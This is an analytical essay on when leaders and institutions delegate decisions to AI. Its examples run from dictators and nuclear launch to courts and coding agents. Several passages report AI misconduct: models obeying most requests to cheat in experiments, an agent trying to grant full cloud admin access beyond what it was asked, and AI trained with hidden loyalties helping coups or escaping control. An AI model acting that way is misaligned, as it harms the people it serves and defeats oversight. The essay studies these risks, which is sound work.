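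The second experiment blocked every discount that managers proposed for a random selection of products, and had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the better half of the discounts reduced profits. Managers know about fashion trends that the software misses, but they set one discount for all countries, while the software can vary it by country. Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked for Zalando, recommend letting good overrides through and blocking bad ones, a decision that software would help to make.

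### Why couldn't reluctant managers stop it?

Liu, Yue, Leung and Zhang (2025) followed 875 store managers in *Find the Good. Seek the Unity*, published in Management Information Systems Quarterly, and found that those who recognised what the AI could do delegated more over time, while others reduced its role. They used a hidden Markov model to infer each manager's willingness to delegate from what the manager actually handed over, and to track how it changed. Each group's experience with the AI influenced its next decision, so the gap between the groups widened. Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better, though good managers may have been quicker to see what the AI could do.

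A split like this weakens resistance. If half the managers delegate and their stores do better, head office has a reason to push the other half to delegate and figures to show them. Head office can also run a trial, as the car-parts retailer did, because one bad order in one store does little damage, whereas an army at war can't randomly assign half its batteries to automatic fire.

Vendor managers and drivers, like loan officers, didn't own the businesses they worked in. The reluctant managers were also spending the company's money, and the company could change the default or demand a reason for every override. Employers were under pressure too. UPS, for example, faced competitors with lower labour costs.

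The executives who imposed the software had personally made few of the decisions it took over. Amazon's senior team had not been choosing how many bottles of Tide to send to each warehouse, and it kept control of the targets. So these cases are good evidence that employees' wish for control rarely stops a determined employer, but we can infer little from them about what executives would do if software threatened to take over their own decisions.

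Employees have more bargaining power when they know something the company can't easily collect. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested that the car-parts buyers might use what they hear from suppliers to choose which products to sell, while the software decides which stores should stock them. That arrangement would suit buyers as long as suppliers prefer to confide in a person.

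## When does the wish for control speed delegation up?

When head offices took discretion away from loan officers and Amazon's vendor managers, they gave machines decisions that subordinates had been making, not decisions of their own. Every leader works through subordinates, who may shirk, leak secrets, refuse an order or try to take the leader's job. A leader who wants control should therefore compare a machine with the person it would replace. If the machine looks more obedient, wanting control is a reason to delegate to it, perhaps even before it does the job as well as the person.

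Rulers have the strongest version of this reason, since a disloyal general can cost them their lives as well as their office.

### Why rulers choose mediocre ministers

Egorov and Sonin (2011) explain in *Dictators and Their Viziers* why a dictator might prefer a minister who is bad at the job. Gehlbach, a political scientist building on their work, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, an enemy of the ruler offers the minister a reward for changing sides. Most such enemies would fail, so a minister who can't tell a strong one from a weak one is safer staying loyal. An able minister can tell, and changes sides exactly when the ruler is in real danger. Threatening traitors with death helps less than it seems, because a ruler who has lost power can't carry out the threat. Insecure rulers therefore tend to pick mediocre ministers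 and put up with worse government.

The military equivalent is coup-proofing, which means organising the forces so that officers find it hard to overthrow the government. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria kept parallel armies to balance the regular one and gave sensitive commands to men with family or religious ties to the ruler. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how rulers who fear a coup weaken their armies by promoting officers for loyalty, limiting realistic training and discouraging units from communicating with each other. In Talmadge's account, Iraq fought better against Iran after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these restrictions late in the war.

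An AI system could change this trade-off. Suppose an able minister does work worth 100 a year to a ruler but has a 10% chance each year of overthrowing the ruler. A mediocre minister does work worth 80 and has a 2% chance of doing so. An AI system does work worth 90, and the ruler puts the chance that it helps to overthrow them at 1%. The last two columns show the value of the work minus the expected loss from being overthrown.

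| | Value of the work | Chance of overthrow | Net value if losing power costs nothing | Net value if losing power costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able minister | 100 | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| Mediocre minister | 80 | 2% | 80 | 70 |
| AI system | 90 | 1% | 90 | 85 |

A ruler who cares only about good government keeps the able minister until the AI does better work, but one who would lose 500 by being overthrown switches to the AI now, while it is still the worse administrator. In this example, any ruler who would lose more than about 111 switches early. The wish for control speeds up delegation here, whereas it delayed automation in the factory because the owner who wanted control was also the one placing the orders.

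Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader could attempt a coup with almost no human supporters if AI systems replaced soldiers, civil servants and workers and put that leader's instructions above the law. Even dictators depend on these people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official obeyed, but the episode badly damaged Nixon.

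Davidson and his co-authors think a leader could want such systems without planning a coup, since obedient staff are useful for ordinary purposes too. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

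This is consistent with Davidson's view elsewhere that heads of state will refuse to give up their positions. The same president might never let an AI choose a successor but gladly let one command the palace guard. But the argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas like strategy and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues also give leaders a reason for restraint, which is that the next leader would inherit the same tools. Leaders do sometimes leave power unused, as George Washington and most of his successors did when they chose not to seek a third term.

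### What China slowed and what it hurried

China's purchases of facial recognition technology offer some evidence that governments buy AI to keep control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest led to larger government purchases of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. ScienceBlog reports that they catalogued 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and examined nearly 3 million government contracts. According to MIT News, deploying the technology also increased the country's capacity to innovate, which would make the next purchase more attractive.

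These officials were worried about the public, however, not their own ministers. Facial recognition cameras can do the work of many watchers and informants, but a police officer still decides whom to arrest. The study therefore shows that fear of losing control can speed up the purchase of AI, but not whether rulers would trust AI in place of senior officials.

China's national policy is a broader test, because the Communist Party cares about political control and has no opposition or independent court to stop it from holding AI back. The policy began with rules on what chatbots tell the public. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. A provider whose service could influence public opinion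 must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the state. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model (by retraining, for example) and report the matter.

These rules did slow public access to some AI products. Conventus Law noted reports that Apple had removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store before the rules took effect. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules came into force. Ordinary testing may explain part of this five-month delay.

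The final rules were also milder than the draft published in April 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, found that the government had toned down several of the obligations on providers and gave "equal importance to development and security". More important for delegation, the rules cover only services offered to the public. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, also say the rules focus mainly on the safety of content on public-facing services. A Chinese factory that let a model order parts would not have to file anything under the rules.

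Two years later, in August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" plan to push adoption. The plan calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The United States Studies Centre points out that nobody has explained how officials will measure this rate. Since the target covers both agents and devices such as AI-equipped phones, China could make much of the required progress without delegating any important decisions.

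The plan covers the state's own work, calling for more AI in government services, public security, and the "command and decision-making" involved in keeping the public safe. A party that mainly feared losing control of its own offices to AI would have left those areas out. In the same weeks, IAPP reports, China brought in a law on labelling AI-generated content, so it was tightening control over what people see while encouraging institutions to use more AI.

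Chinese officials have also worried for some time about machines escaping control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework of September 2024, whose drafters couldn't rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and users should keep the final decision. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

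The starkest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, in an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities), Qing Yuan warns, AI might develop aims that conflict with what people expect of it and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also worries that automated command systems leave less time for military decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could escalate a conflict. *Qiushi*'s website repeated these warnings eleven days later.

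Yet Qing Yuan wants regulators to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to realise AI's full economic value, within red lines that nobody may cross. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the essay does not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The post also reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that, according to the US treasury secretary, Xi and President Trump agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

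China's wish for control delayed public chatbots by months and shaped what they can say. It also shaped the rules for agents, which, at least on paper, reserve the final decision for the user. It has not visibly slowed the use of AI inside companies and government, which the state is trying to accelerate. It is harder to say how much of that acceleration comes from wanting control. The AI Plus plan is mostly about economic growth, and rivalry with the United States would be enough to explain ambitious targets. The facial-recognition purchases are better evidence that the wish for control speeds adoption, because they followed unrest.

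### Delegating to escape blame

Leaders may also hand a decision to AI because they don't want to answer for it. Fear of liability can make a firm require a human signature on every order, but it has the opposite effect if managers think they can blame the software. For example, landlords have used a pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and it fixed prices unlawfully without anyone having to instruct it to break the law.

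*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this kind of deniability. In one, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

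| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose the example data that trained the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants cheated most when they could use a dial to ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. A politician who tells an AI system to cut welfare spending by a tenth, and lets it choose whose benefits to end, is in a similar position.

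But this experiment shows only what people ask for once they have to delegate. In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could use it or report for themselves. About half delegated whichever method of instruction was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the instructions were vague enough to let them escape blame. In later studies, after trying both human and machine agents, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. These results give no sign that a chance to escape blame makes people delegate more. But participants had little to be blamed for, with 25 cents to gain, and a minister who might go to prison could well choose differently.

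The effect on honesty isn't universal either. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when artificial agents acted for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

The same experiments support the argument about obedience more firmly. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% of such requests in a tax-reporting game and 95% in the die game. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban at the end of the user's message was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating, but a leader who wants obedience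 won't add one.

### Who controls the obedient machine?

In the example of the ruler and the two ministers, the 1% chance that the AI would help to overthrow the ruler was only the ruler's guess. If the true figure is above 4%, the mediocre minister was a better choice than the AI, and if it is above 8%, both ministers were. A ruler who replaces unreliable officials with AI comes to depend on the company that made it, and on that company having made it correctly.

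Davidson and colleagues worry most about the companies that make AI. The head of an AI company could secretly have its systems trained to be loyal to him or her personally, and those systems could then build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation, which the army might buy. Inspectors would struggle to find it if their own AI was weaker than the company's. A misaligned system could betray everyone, including the company. Davidson and colleagues think a leader might use such a system to seize power and then lose that power to the system.

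Replacing commanders with copies of one AI system can make a coup more likely even if the system is more reliable than they were. Suppose a coup needs three of a country's five commanders, and each has a 10% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are disloyal is about 0.9%. If all five are replaced with copies of an AI system that has a 4% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance of a successful coup rises to 4%, because the copies would share that loyalty. With five unrelated systems, each with the same 4% risk, it would be only 0.06%. This is why Davidson and colleagues advise armed forces to buy AI from several independent suppliers, which works only if the systems really are unrelated. The advice should appeal to a ruler who already keeps two rival armies.

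Human plotters recruit one another, so 0.9% is too low for them. But recruiting is also how rulers catch them, because anyone they approach may inform the secret police. Copies of a compromised system don't need to recruit anyone, so they avoid this risk.

Leaders may not notice a disloyal AI system in time. They are quick to notice suppliers who openly set limits, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. They also notice foreign suppliers. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Senior Chinese officials can hardly be unaware of misaligned AI either, since the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* has discussed human extinction. But it is much harder to tell whether a particular system is disloyal than to know that some systems might be. Davidson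 hopes that truthful AI advisers will warn leaders, but such advisers won't help if they come from the same compromised company.

A ruler may also have little reason to examine the risks of delegating closely, because the harm can come after their death. In the 1240s al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, bought large numbers of mamluks, enslaved soldiers who had no local ties and had stood by him when other troops deserted. They served him faithfully until he died in November 1249. The following May they killed his son and heir, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt for the next 267 years.

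## Where have humans kept control, and why?

Because of selection bias, the famous cases overstate how often institutions delegate decisions to machines. Historians have written about trading floors and loan desks because machines took over there. An office that considered a formula, rejected it and carried on as before gives them little to write about. Suppose 100 institutions could each have handed some decision to a machine, and 60 did. If researchers write up 50 of those 60 but only 5 of the 40 that refused, a reader who counts the published cases will conclude that 91% delegated.

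Cases where people kept control may help explain why others lost it, if people kept control under conditions that were missing in the other cases. They can't show how often people keep control, because anyone who looks for refusals will find some, and nobody has a full list of the decisions that machines could have made. Four decisions are useful for this comparison: launching nuclear weapons, forecasting inside companies, setting interest rates and sentencing criminals. Most involve a formula or a market instead of AI, but in each case somebody could have let a mechanical result settle the matter.

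### Nuclear launch

A country's nuclear weapons must work whenever its leader orders their use, or an enemy might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack. They must also never go off by accident or on unauthorized orders. Feaver (2017), a political scientist at Duke University, called this the always/never dilemma in his Senate committee testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. He said that measures that help with one half of the dilemma can harm the other.

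President Eisenhower gave up some control over nuclear weapons to make retaliation more certain. A Soviet strike on Washington could have killed him before he ordered a response, so in the late 1950s he authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. He couldn't know when or how they would use that permission. Spreading the authority made it harder for an enemy to prevent a response, but it also made it more likely that an officer would fire in confusion.

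From 1962 the United States fitted some nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon inert until somebody enters a code, to prevent unauthorized use. The locks helped the president control people who might ignore his orders, and a ruler might hope to use an obedient AI in the same way. However, Feaver warns of a "paradox of control", in which commanders who restrict their subordinates too tightly drive them to invent workarounds that the commanders may not know about or understand.

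The Soviet Union came closest to letting a machine decide. Its Perimeter system entered service in 1985 and, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still reach the military high command.
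4. If it could not, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it. Even with the officers, the system could have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire in response to a radar warning.

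Feaver told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought this would be foolhardy. People make mistakes, but they can also catch them. Keating recounts that in 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false.

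That reason concerns the quality of the decision, so a leader with no attachment to power would share it. There is also weaker evidence that leaders want to keep control for its own sake. Feaver mentions proposals to make other officials certify a launch order in some circumstances. A second signature would guard against a reckless order, yet American presidents have kept the sole right to order a launch. They also have a practical reason to keep it, since a second official might be slow to respond or might have been killed.

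Presidents can keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons because deciding faster gains them little. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Submarines at sea would survive the attack, so a president who waits can still retaliate, whereas a warship captain who waits may lose the ship. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a research institute, argued that time pressure is dangerous mainly because presidents may think they must either fire at once or do nothing. They might then retaliate after a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack. The institute proposed giving presidents the option of a delayed response.

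In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

By late 2026 the two governments had widened the promise without making it enforceable. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that neither includes any means of enforcement or verification. In November, President Trump and Xi reached an agreement that covers every major military operation, not only nuclear launches,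 according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But it requires only that a human be "involved". Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches missiles but have still made no formal commitment against one.

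American law has moved slowly in the same direction. In its defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons should still require "positive human actions", according to the AGORA database's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. But the section is titled a "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a stricter draft, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill would also stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee's draft would not, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft had apparently not become law by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*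 (2026) compared it with a version that the full House had passed.

AI has meanwhile moved closer to the decision. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to their mission because it helps them interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) and worries that operations will become too fast for humans to oversee both the war plans and the final order. A president given ten minutes and an AI's summary of the radar data would keep formal authority, but would have little chance of noticing an error in the summary.

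### Corporate prediction markets

Some companies have run prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will launch on time. A contract might pay $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 40 cents, the bettors collectively put the chance at about 40%, even if the project's manager has promised an on-time launch. A company that runs such a market delegates only the forecast, unless it also commits to acting on the price.

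In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous third company, which their 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower. At that upper end, if the experts typically missed by 100 units, the market would have missed by about 87.

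The economist Alex Tabarrok summed up the findings in the title of a Marginal Revolution post, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted such markets for decades, replied that whether they worked depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had stopped running them. Information Transfer Economics' *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) records the exchange.

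Hanson thinks managers reject prediction markets because the prices threaten their authority. A manager who sets a deadline wants the staff to behave as if they will meet it, which is harder when they can see that the market puts their chance at 40%. If the project runs late, the manager would also find it harder to claim that nobody could have seen it coming, because the prices had already shown the risk. On this account, managers are protecting their reputations at least as much as their right to decide.

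Another possible explanation is that corporate markets have practical flaws. Cowgill and Zitzewitz list several weaknesses, including too few traders, small rewards and traders with an interest in the outcome. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that Google's markets were too optimistic, and that this bias was stronger among new employees and on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar trades. An executive could reasonably decide that a slightly better forecast, driven partly by employees' mood, wasn't worth the staff time.

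Comparing the markets a company closed with those it kept could help tell the explanations apart. If Hanson is right, managers should shut down bets on their own deadlines but tolerate bets on the oil price, whereas both kinds should have faded if employees simply lost interest. Without that comparison, the more ordinary explanations seem enough to explain the closures themselves. Google employees also started a second internal market in 2020, which managers could have forbidden if the first had frightened them.

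Hanson's argument better explains why companies didn't fix thin markets by offering larger prizes, as they could have done if they badly wanted accurate forecasts. Companies pay consultants a great deal for forecasts that may be no more accurate, but consultants report privately to the executive who hired them.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, raises its interest rate to slow inflation and lowers it to support employment. In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a short formula came close to the rates it had recently chosen:

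rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the figures are percentages, and the output gap is how far output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. At the end of 2021, American prices were rising by about 6% a year and output was roughly at its sustainable level. The Taylor rule therefore gives an interest rate of 2 + 6 + 2 + 0 = 10%, while the Fed's actual rate was close to zero.

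For the past thirty years, the Fed could have set American interest rates with a spreadsheet, using John Taylor's formula. Neither Taylor nor the Republicans in Congress who later tried to bind the Fed to a stated rule wanted officials to follow the formula mechanically. The Republicans' bill, which the House passed in November 2015, would have made the Fed publish a rule of its own choosing, explain how it differed from Taylor's, and justify any departure. Government auditors would have checked whether the Fed complied.

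Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, opposed the bill. The year before, she had told Congress that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". The House passed similar provisions again in 2017, but the Senate passed neither bill.

Yellen had good arguments against obeying a formula. In the recession of 2009, Taylor's formula called for a rate below zero. Economists also revise their estimates of the output gap for years, so a bad estimate can make a rule produce the wrong rate. A rate of 10% at the end of 2021 might have caused a severe recession in order to reduce inflation that came partly from broken supply chains. But a rule would have made the Fed start raising its rate sooner. The Fed waited until March 2022 and eventually had to take the rate above 5%.

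But these arguments don't fully explain the Fed's resistance, because the bill would have let the Fed depart from its rule. Its leaders also feared that politicians would use the audits to press for the interest rates they wanted. That fear could reflect a reasonable concern about inflation, but also a dislike of being second-guessed. Since 2017 the Fed's reports to Congress have usually shown what several rules would prescribe. The Fed has therefore accepted formulas as advice, while its committee still sets the rate.

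### Sentencing

In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges a risk score for many people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend from facts such as age and criminal record. The state recommended keeping people with low scores out of prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, and the paper's 2024 version found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

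The judges were often lenient with young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the formula counts youth against them, while courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. On this point the judges had an aim other than predicting reoffending, which is not the same as wanting to stay in charge. Giving judges a score that ignored age would show how much of their resistance came from this disagreement. However, Stevenson and Doleac also noticed that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which a constant disagreement about youth can't easily explain.

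Something similar happened in Kentucky, which Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined alongside Virginia. A 2011 law made judges consider a risk score before setting bail. More defendants went free at first, but the effect wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

A recommendation can also change what a judge risks by being lenient. Albright (2023) found that algorithms influence decisions by changing incentives as well as by supplying information. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can cite it in their defense. Albright also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others.

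Many states use risk assessment tools in court but do not let them make the decision. The online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists Alabama, Colorado and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

Legislators can limit judges' discretion. From 1987, federal judges had to follow guidelines that turned the crime and the defendant's record into a range of months in prison. No computer was involved, but the guidelines took away much of the judges' discretion, and many judges hated them. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. It based the decision on the right to a jury trial, because judges had been raising sentences on facts that no jury had found, but this was also a ruling by judges on a limit to judges' power.

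### What do these cases share?

The table answers the five questions from the opening section for each case.

| | Nuclear launch | Prediction markets | Interest rates | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to keep control? | Heads of state | Project managers, if Hanson is right | The Fed's leaders | Individual judges |
| What did it cost, and who paid? | A risk that no reply follows an attack; everyone | Slightly worse forecasts; shareholders | Extra inflation or unemployment in some years; the public | No clear cost in Virginia; any would fall on defendants and victims |
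| Who could overrule them? | Almost nobody | Senior executives | Congress and the president together | Legislatures and higher courts |
| How long was the delay? | Over 40 years | About 20 years since Google's first market | Over 30 years | Over 20 years in Virginia |
| How much real authority remained? | The final order, though AI shapes the evidence | Nearly all | Nearly all | Most |

Rivals put little pressure on these people to delegate. A court doesn't lose defendants to another court with better software, and no other central bank can issue dollars. Nuclear powers are rivals, but a country whose submarines are safe gains almost nothing from an automatic launch. Prediction markets are the exception because companies do compete, but no rival seems to have taken anyone's customers by forecasting its deadlines better. In the model of two rival factories, a modest wish for control can survive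 when delegating brings such a small gain.

Speed was worth little as well. The Fed's committee normally meets eight times a year, and a judge can take weeks over a sentence.

Some of the errors would have been impossible to undo, because nobody can recall a missile or give back years spent in prison. The Fed can reverse a bad interest rate decision at its next meeting, though people who lost their jobs may take much longer to recover. A bad forecast of a launch date does no lasting harm, so fear of irreversible mistakes can't be the reason managers gave up on prediction markets.

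In all four cases, the people who stood to lose power could block the change or had allies who could. Presidents and judges made the decision themselves. Managers could ignore a price. The Fed could reject a rule itself, and although it couldn't veto a law, it had enough support in Washington to stop Congress from imposing one.

The cases where decisions were automated also fit this pattern. Loan officers, delivery drivers and Amazon's vendor managers had no veto, and they lost control. Members of the New York Stock Exchange had a veto and held out for decades, until a regulator stopped protecting them from faster markets. Selection bias can't easily explain this contrast, because the contrast appears among famous cases of automation as well as among cases where people refused it. But these are only a handful of cases, and a veto may matter only where competition is weak anyway.

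### Which of these conditions could AI remove?

AI could make speed matter in nuclear war. Submarines let a president wait because enemies can't find them, but AI might one day locate them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Leaders might then fear losing their weapons if they hesitated. AI could also shorten the time to decide by causing confusion. American and Chinese experts warned in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that a system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked.

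AI cannot make a launch reversible. It might make mistakes rarer, but that would be very hard to prove. If a system runs for n years without a false launch, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Showing from experience alone that the rate was under one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 years without a false launch. Simulations could help, but only if they included the kinds of surprise that nobody had thought of. Leaders will therefore have a genuine safety reason to keep a person in the launch sequence for a long time.

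For companies, AI could remove most of the mundane reasons for giving up on prediction markets. A language model can estimate the chance that a project will finish on time without traders, prizes or employees' time. If managers still refuse to allow such forecasts of their own deadlines, Hanson's explanation will look much stronger. A company that used the forecasts well might also start to win customers from its rivals, which no company seems to have done with a prediction market.

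Courts and central banks would face little new competition, so better AI alone wouldn't force them to delegate. Their veto is set by law, so it would remain however good AI became. But a veto protects their formal right to decide better than their actual control over decisions. A judge today can depart from a risk score by choosing a different sentence. If an AI system also drafted the written reasons, the judge could agree just by signing, but to disagree would have to write new reasons and defend them on appeal.

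## Are AI companies and their customers keeping control of AI agents?

AI agents are systems that can act by themselves by running code or sending messages. A programmer who works with one may get hundreds of requests for approval in a day. Many programmers have stopped checking each request, although they still make most of the decisions about what to build. The leaders of the companies that make these agents are unusually outspoken about keeping humans in control. They have paused or delayed some development, but they have also handed much of their own companies' work to AI.

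### How users treat the approve button

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate alone can't show whether anyone reads the requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 48% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let almost any command run without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

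A programmer who gets 100 requests a day and spends 30 seconds checking each one properly loses 50 minutes, or about a tenth of the working day. That is close to the 10% that people in laboratory experiments typically give up to keep a decision. But reading a list of commands probably gives much less sense of being in charge than choosing a card or a lottery does, so it isn't surprising that many programmers won't spend that time.

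### Lost control or better supervision?

In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents, asking how much autonomy people allow and how that changes with experience. People new to Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it at least 750 times did so in over 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

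Both changes make sense if users are moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent as it runs. Beginners can refuse a bad action when asked to approve it, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) acknowledges that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the change may come from users learning how to work in a way they already preferred.

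But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more control. Suppose an agent takes ten actions per turn, and a user who approves requests by hand refuses 3% of them, each independently of the others. If all ten actions need permission, the user refuses something in 26% of turns. If only three do, for instance because the agent can read files without asking, the user refuses something in 9% of turns, the same rate at which experienced users interrupt. So depending on how many actions need permission, experienced users may be stepping in as often as people who approve requests by hand, or only about a third as often.

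The stronger evidence for better supervision is that users keep control of the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and listed who made each meaningful decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action.

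People who understood a task well delegated more of the work. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice's, and experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in success that Anthropic could verify. These users gave up decisions that mattered little to them, like a factory owner who decides what to make and lets software buy the bolts.

Some of those smaller decisions matter, though. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up access for someone to read billing records. Claude instead tried to grant full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it. The employee had made the right planning decision, but how Claude chose to carry it out could have done serious harm.

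Reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't fully solve this problem, because people seem to review less carefully over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who check code written by AI agents. According to a blog post, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), the study covers more than 11,000 reviews, and as reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 28% fewer comments on the code. They might have learned that the agent deserved more trust, had too much to review, or got used to approving.

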